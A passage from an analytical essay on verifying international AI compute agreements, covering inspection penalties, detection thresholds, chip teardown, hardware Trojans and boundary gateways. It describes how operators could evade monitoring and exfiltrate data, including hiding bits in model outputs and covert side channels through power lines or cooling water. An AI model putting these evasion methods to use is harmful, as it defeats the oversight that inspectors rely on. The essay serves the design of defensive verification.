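A permanent commission of experts could handle the requests for clarification. The United States and the Soviet Union created one under their 1972 arms agreements to consider compliance questions. For the next step, Baker and colleagues point to the IAEA, which often responds to ambiguous findings by taking a new inventory of a nuclear facility. A new inventory is slow and expensive, but the expense gives a Prover a reason to keep good records and avoid suspicious errors.

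Each step needs a deadline, because a guilty Prover could otherwise keep cooperating until it had finished its forbidden training run. Pausing the data centre would prevent that, but if the operator is honest, a pause of several weeks could cost more than all the chips the inspectors destroy. The Verifier might therefore pause only the suspect batch of chips, unless there was evidence of a wider problem.

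A Prover that sees an altered chip on the inspectors' list could also refuse to hand over the chip. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal as a violation in itself. The treaty could also presume that a party that refuses is hiding something, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Other states can recognise a refusal without a microscope or an intelligence source, so *a* is likely to be higher than for a Trojan.

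The penalty for refusing an inspection has to match the penalty for tampering. Suppose that refusing ends a guilty Prover's gain but carries a penalty of only 1 instead of 4. The Prover would then refuse whenever the list included an altered chip, and its threshold would rise from 20% to 50%. A strict rule is hard on a Prover with an honest reason to refuse, such as a chip that still holds military data. Both sides could agree beforehand on how to erase such data under supervision.

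A patient cheat may avoid all these steps by staying within the normal rate of false alarms. Suppose a sample from an honest data centre contains three unexplained mismatches on average, and tampering adds one more. If inspectors investigate only when they find seven or more, they will investigate an honest Prover about 3% of the time, but catch this cheat only 11% of the time. That is below the 20% threshold even if every investigation leads to the full penalty. A lower limit would catch more cheats but also lead to more investigations of honest data centres.

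Inspectors can make this strategy riskier by adding up results across data centres. Suppose the Prover has 12 such data centres and tampers in all of them. The samples would contain 48 mismatches on average, compared with 36 if the Prover were honest. A limit of 47 on the total would still flag an honest Prover less than 5% of the time, but would catch the tampering about 58% of the time. The total would not expose a Prover that tampers at only one site.

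A pattern of small anomalies is weak grounds for imposing the full penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties in this case, to deter a Prover from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. At a quarter of the full penalty, the threshold for deterrence is 50%, so a 58% chance of being flagged still deters. An honest Prover's expected loss from false alarms also falls by three quarters, which makes the rule easier to accept.

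## Whether inspection favours the defender or the attacker

Penalties make getting caught worse for an attacker, but the attacker can respond by spending more on staying hidden. The offence-defence balance here compares what the defender must spend to make tampering unprofitable with what the attacker must spend to make it profitable again. If the attacker can keep doing so for much less than the defender spends, inspection favours the attacker.

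MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study of how a Prover might smuggle data out of a monitored building, similarly defines defence-dominance as the attacker's expected loss from detection outweighing its expected reward. The author is "not sure" which side destructive teardown favours, but has the intuition that a capable agency's teardowns would greatly change the attacker's calculation, partly because a laboratory has almost unlimited time to examine hardware taken off-site.

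### Why defence might win

In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects defenders to have the advantage, mainly because a covert attacker has to get past every check at every attempt. For example, a Prover who sabotages the Verifier's monitors must also make them produce believable false records, because the Verifier would notice if the records stopped.

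A Prover with a large forbidden project also gains little by using fewer altered chips for longer, because inspectors destroy more chips in the meantime. Suppose the project needs 1,000 altered chips for a month in a data centre with 100,000 chips, and inspectors destroy 23 random chips a month. With a perfect laboratory, they have about a 21% chance of catching the Prover. If the Prover instead altered only 100 chips and ran them for ten months, inspectors would destroy 230 chips and still have about a 21% chance. As long as the altered chips stay in place, the chance of detection depends on the number of altered chips multiplied by the months they are in use.

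A bigger project is therefore very cheap to deter. If it needs 10,000 of the 100,000 chips for a year, the low end of Baker's 2023 assumption for a serious violation, inspectors who destroy one chip a month have a 72% chance of catching it. At $30,000 a chip, the 12 chips destroyed over the year cost $360,000.

### Why offence might win

These figures hold only if the laboratory recognises the Trojan, so a well-funded Prover would work on disguising it. The Prover pays for the design once and can use it in every chip. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are altered and a better disguise lowers the laboratory's detection rate *d* from 50% to 5%. If the laboratory's misses are independent, inspectors must destroy about 450 chips instead of 45 for a 20% chance of catching the Prover, which raises the cost from about $1.3 million to $13 million. If the laboratory cannot detect the disguised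 Trojan at all, destroying more chips does not help, and inspectors need a new technique.

Attackers can also rehearse on replicas, as Cankaya acknowledges, but inspectors who examine stored chips years later with newer instruments may find a Trojan that today's instruments miss.

An attacker who needs only one altered device can also choose where to put it. MIRI's list of ways to get data out of a server includes radio, power cables, ultrasound through metal and voltage signals in cooling water. Optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick and can be hidden inside almost any solid object. Suppose an attacker could hide an implant in any of 20 kinds of component, and the defender must spend $50,000 on each kind for a 20% chance of finding an implant there. Covering all 20 would cost the defender $1 million, while the attacker has to design only one implant. If the defender skips one kind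 of component to save money, an attacker who learns of this will hide the implant there.

### The balance for each attacker

The balance depends on who is tampering and how much hardware they need.

| Attacker | Cheapest way to restore the profit | What the defender must then do | Which side inspection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover hiding a large training run | Design a Trojan that the laboratory can't recognise | Develop a technique that finds it | Defence, if the laboratory can recognise at least some well-disguised Trojans |
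| Verifier spying through its own monitoring equipment | Alter one monitor instead of many | Destroy most of the copies and check what the rest transmit | Defence, if the equipment is cheap and simple |
| Supplier or outside state stealing data | Alter one device among thousands | Destroy a large share of the hardware | Offence |

The Prover's position improves if it can break the rules with only a few chips. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which needn't take much hardware. Random teardown would be about as weak against a Prover doing this as it is against a spy.

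A Verifier that uses its monitors to spy risks being caught, because the Prover hosts the monitors and can take some apart. In Cankaya's design, an optical splitter also gives the Prover a copy of everything the monitors send out, so a Trojan in a monitor would need another way to send data to the Verifier.

Outside attackers have the best odds of evading inspection. To defend against them, data-centre owners would do better to spend their money on limiting what an altered device can reach and transmit.

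### Whether the layers are independent

The argument that inspection favours the defender relies heavily on combining several imperfect checks. Four independent checks that each catch 30% of tampering attempts would together catch 76%. Baker and colleagues describe their six ways of verifying compliance as "largely independent", and Aarne and Petrie use the same words about the checks in their production scheme.

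In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, however, a single international body could supervise the factory, assign chips to testing sites, test them and image the final sample. The attacker would then need only one well-placed accomplice, instead of having to succeed four separate times.

Suppose the attacker has a 25% chance of corrupting that body. The four checks would then catch 57% of attempts on average, but this average overstates the deterrent effect because the attacker knows whether it has succeeded in corrupting the body. If it has, it expects not to be caught and tampers, so deterrence fails a quarter of the time. If two rival agencies ran two checks each and the attacker had an independent 25% chance of corrupting each agency, it would corrupt both only about 6% of the time. If it corrupted only one, the other agency's two checks would still catch 51% of attempts, well above the 20% threshold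 in the running example.

Aarne and Petrie partly address this by proposing that someone other than the manufacturer test the chips, ideally the international body, several member states or both. They also propose having staff from each major bloc at the production sites.

Some layers share equipment as well as management. One of Baker and colleagues' layers uses network taps, and another uses analog sensors such as power meters. These collect different data, but both layers would probably need secure computers to analyse it, and if they shared those computers, a Trojan in them could falsify both results. Baker and colleagues' on-chip layer relies on the AI chip to report on itself. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes monitors built into an AI chip to protect a model's weights from attacks that flip stored bits, and concedes that a Trojan inserted during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor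 on the chip.

Three more layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A small, loyal team that lies well could defeat both the whistleblower programmes and the interviews. Layers can also weaken each other. Baker and colleagues note that better security for AI systems may make it harder to hack into those systems to verify compliance.

Checks on hardware and checks on people are probably the most independent pair, because an engineer could still reveal a Trojan that is undetectable under a microscope. A Prover altering thousands of chips also needs more engineers than a spy altering one, so more people could reveal the tampering.

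### What inspectors learn from a rival's chips

A laboratory that takes apart a rival's chip to look for a Trojan also learns how the chip works. *From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (2026), a review of two decades of research on reconstructing circuits, lists finding Trojans and discovering vulnerabilities among the uses of these techniques.

The Prover may be harmed more by inspectors finding vulnerabilities than by the loss of trade secrets. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often burn a chip's first start-up program permanently into the hardware, and that researchers have found flaws in Apple's version that no software update can fix. If inspectors found a similar flaw in one of the 100 chips they dismantled, they might gain a way into the 99,900 still running. A treaty could require inspectors to report every vulnerability, but the Prover would have no good way of knowing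 whether they had withheld one.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made a general version of this argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring strict enough to reveal cheating may also expose so much that the inspected state becomes less secure, so it refuses the agreement. Harack and colleagues call this tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine, especially those that cover military or intelligence work.

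Sampling fewer chips does little to protect the design. Inspectors need many chips to catch a Trojan that is in only some of them, but they can learn most of the design from the first few. A Prover that hands over ten chips a year reveals nearly as much about the design as one that hands over 100.

How much the Prover loses depends on what its rival already knows. A rival can buy and dismantle a publicly sold chip, and Baker and colleagues cite reports that much of the leading AI chip technology has already been stolen. The loss would be greater for chips that a state designs and makes only for its own use. Letting the laboratory inspect only a small security module with a published design would reduce the loss in either case, because inspectors would see little that was secret.

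### States without an advanced laboratory

Few states could dismantle a leading chip and interpret the results. In an agreement with many members, the rest would have to rely on the major powers' laboratories or on an international body, which would probably detect less.

Rivalry between the major powers helps the other members to some extent. If American and Chinese laboratories examine chips from the same batch and both find them clean, a third state can believe the result unless it thinks the two are colluding. They might collude if both wanted to hide weaknesses they used for spying. If the laboratories disagree, a state without its own microscopes can't easily tell which one is right.

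Inspection would also be one-sided for a state without a laboratory, which would hand over its chips for others to learn from but learn little from the chips it received. It might reasonably ask for something in exchange, such as training for its technicians or the right to send observers. Aarne and Petrie also propose giving randomly selected devices to security researchers, who could try new and known attacks on them. If researchers in many countries took part, smaller states would have some evidence that didn't come from either major power.

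### What could shift the balance

Smaller circuits favour the attacker for now, because laboratories need more images and have more trouble telling cells apart. Laboratories could offset part of this disadvantage by spending more. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways of working faster: examining different layers on separate copies of a chip, photographing several specimens at once, and using many electron beams on each layer. The industry already uses machines with 260,000 beams each to make the templates for printing chips, but adapting them to inspection would probably be expensive.

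AI may help inspectors more with reading circuits than with preparing specimens. *VeriChat* (2026) presents an AI assistant for checking the security of hardware designs. In a case study, a user who knew nothing about an encryption circuit from an outside supplier found a Trojan in it by chatting with the assistant. The Trojan leaked the secret key through a status light after a rare sequence of three bytes. The developers ran this demonstration themselves, using a Trojan planted in design code. A laboratory would first have to reconstruct the circuit from thousands of imperfect photographs. Attackers could also use a similar assistant to check their Trojans before inserting them.

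If both sides get better tools, the effects may not cancel out. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. The search for accidental flaws in a chip design could work this way. Suppose a design has 20 flaws, and the designer and the attacker each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The table shows the average number of flaws the attacker can use.

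| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the designer can fix what it finds | Usable flaws if nobody can fix them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 |

Designers can fix the flaws they find before manufacture, so very good tools for finding flaws eventually favour the defender. Once the chips are in a data centre, flaws in the circuits usually remain, and better tools keep helping the attacker. AI tools therefore help the defender most if designers use them before production and publish the design early enough for others to search it for flaws too. Baker and colleagues also think AI could lower the cost of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design behaves as specified.

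Growth in the number of chips helps attackers who need to alter only a fixed number of them. But if the most advanced training runs grow at the same rate as data centres, a Prover who wants to match them must alter the same share of chips as before. Inspectors can then keep the same chance of catching the Prover without destroying more chips.

### Relying less on silicon

Cankaya would give up on making complex chips that both rivals can trust, and a growing share of AI verification research is about ways to avoid the problem. Each alternative requires the attacker to do something harder than hiding a few transistors.

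| Alternative | What the attacker must do | What people still have to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate processors from rival suppliers | Get matching Trojans into both sides' chips | The circuit that compares the results, and its enclosure |
| Simple optical parts | Hide electronics in a part that should contain none | The parts, in a laboratory if necessary |
| Monitoring at the data centre's boundary | Hide data in permitted traffic or find another way out | The monitoring equipment, the cables, the building and some of the servers |

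Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors built to the same specification, one from each of two rival blocs. If the two processors produce different results, the device locks. They think the duplication might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device if it believed the blocs weren't colluding.

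Comparing results works well against a Trojan that falsifies them, but it doesn't reveal one that leaks data by radio. A malicious processor can also send a rival one bit of information by deliberately failing a comparison, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many failures to allow before investigating. There is little evidence yet on how well the approach works between rival suppliers. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, an earlier system for running programs safely on untrusted processors, but that system's prototype used 30 identical processors on a single reprogrammable chip.

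Both sides also have to trust the part that compares the results. Aarne and Petrie would put it inside a secure enclosure, or inside several nested enclosures made by different blocs. Inspectors would then have to examine the enclosures, though signs of drilling are much larger than an altered transistor.

Optical splitters are easier to trust because inspectors can check and replace them cheaply. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together, so a microscope may be enough to inspect it. But each side still needs a processor to read the signal.

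### Watching the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that could hide a message, using random numbers that the Prover and Verifier generate together. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals less. It also computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of the contents and sends only these to the Verifier. Later the Verifier can pick some hashes at random and require the Prover to show, in a secure facility, which data produced them and what work the data came from.

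A Trojan inside an AI chip could still run, but its results would have to get past the gateway. The most promising way to do this is to hide them in a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a Prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word), even if the Verifier re-runs the model to check its answers. In the worst case, 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's calculations exactly reproducible could prevent much of this leakage, but Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit is probably futile.

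MIRI's study suggests tolerating leaks of a few kilobits a second. At five kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a twentieth of a second. Monitoring the boundary therefore protects large models much better than short secrets, and a spy with one altered device may want only a key.

The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to physical monitoring. According to MIRI's study, that might involve metal enclosures, filters on power cables, jammers, guards and unannounced inspections. The study estimates that the components for a group of eight server racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the racks. These rough figures come from three weeks of research and exclude guards and inspectors.

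Tearing down ten racks, at the study's price of $4 million each, could destroy $40 million of equipment. Even at the higher estimate, the same money would buy components to protect more than 2,000 racks. The study still recommends occasional teardowns, because a Prover might build an antenna or a sound transmitter into a server where a visiting inspector wouldn't find it.

So the alternatives still require physical inspection, and even a laboratory, but they make the laboratory's work easier. Inspectors would look for antennas, transmitters and stray fibres, which are far larger than a few altered transistors and have no legitimate reason to be there. An X-ray was enough to find the bug in the Moscow typewriter, and it might be enough to find many of these.

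The alternatives are least useful to states that can't make their own processors. Cankaya treats any processor as untrusted unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home. He estimates that it takes years and expensive infrastructure to secure the processors in a network tap well enough for even one side to trust them. A state without advanced factories would still have to trust someone else's processors or find a laboratory able to examine them.
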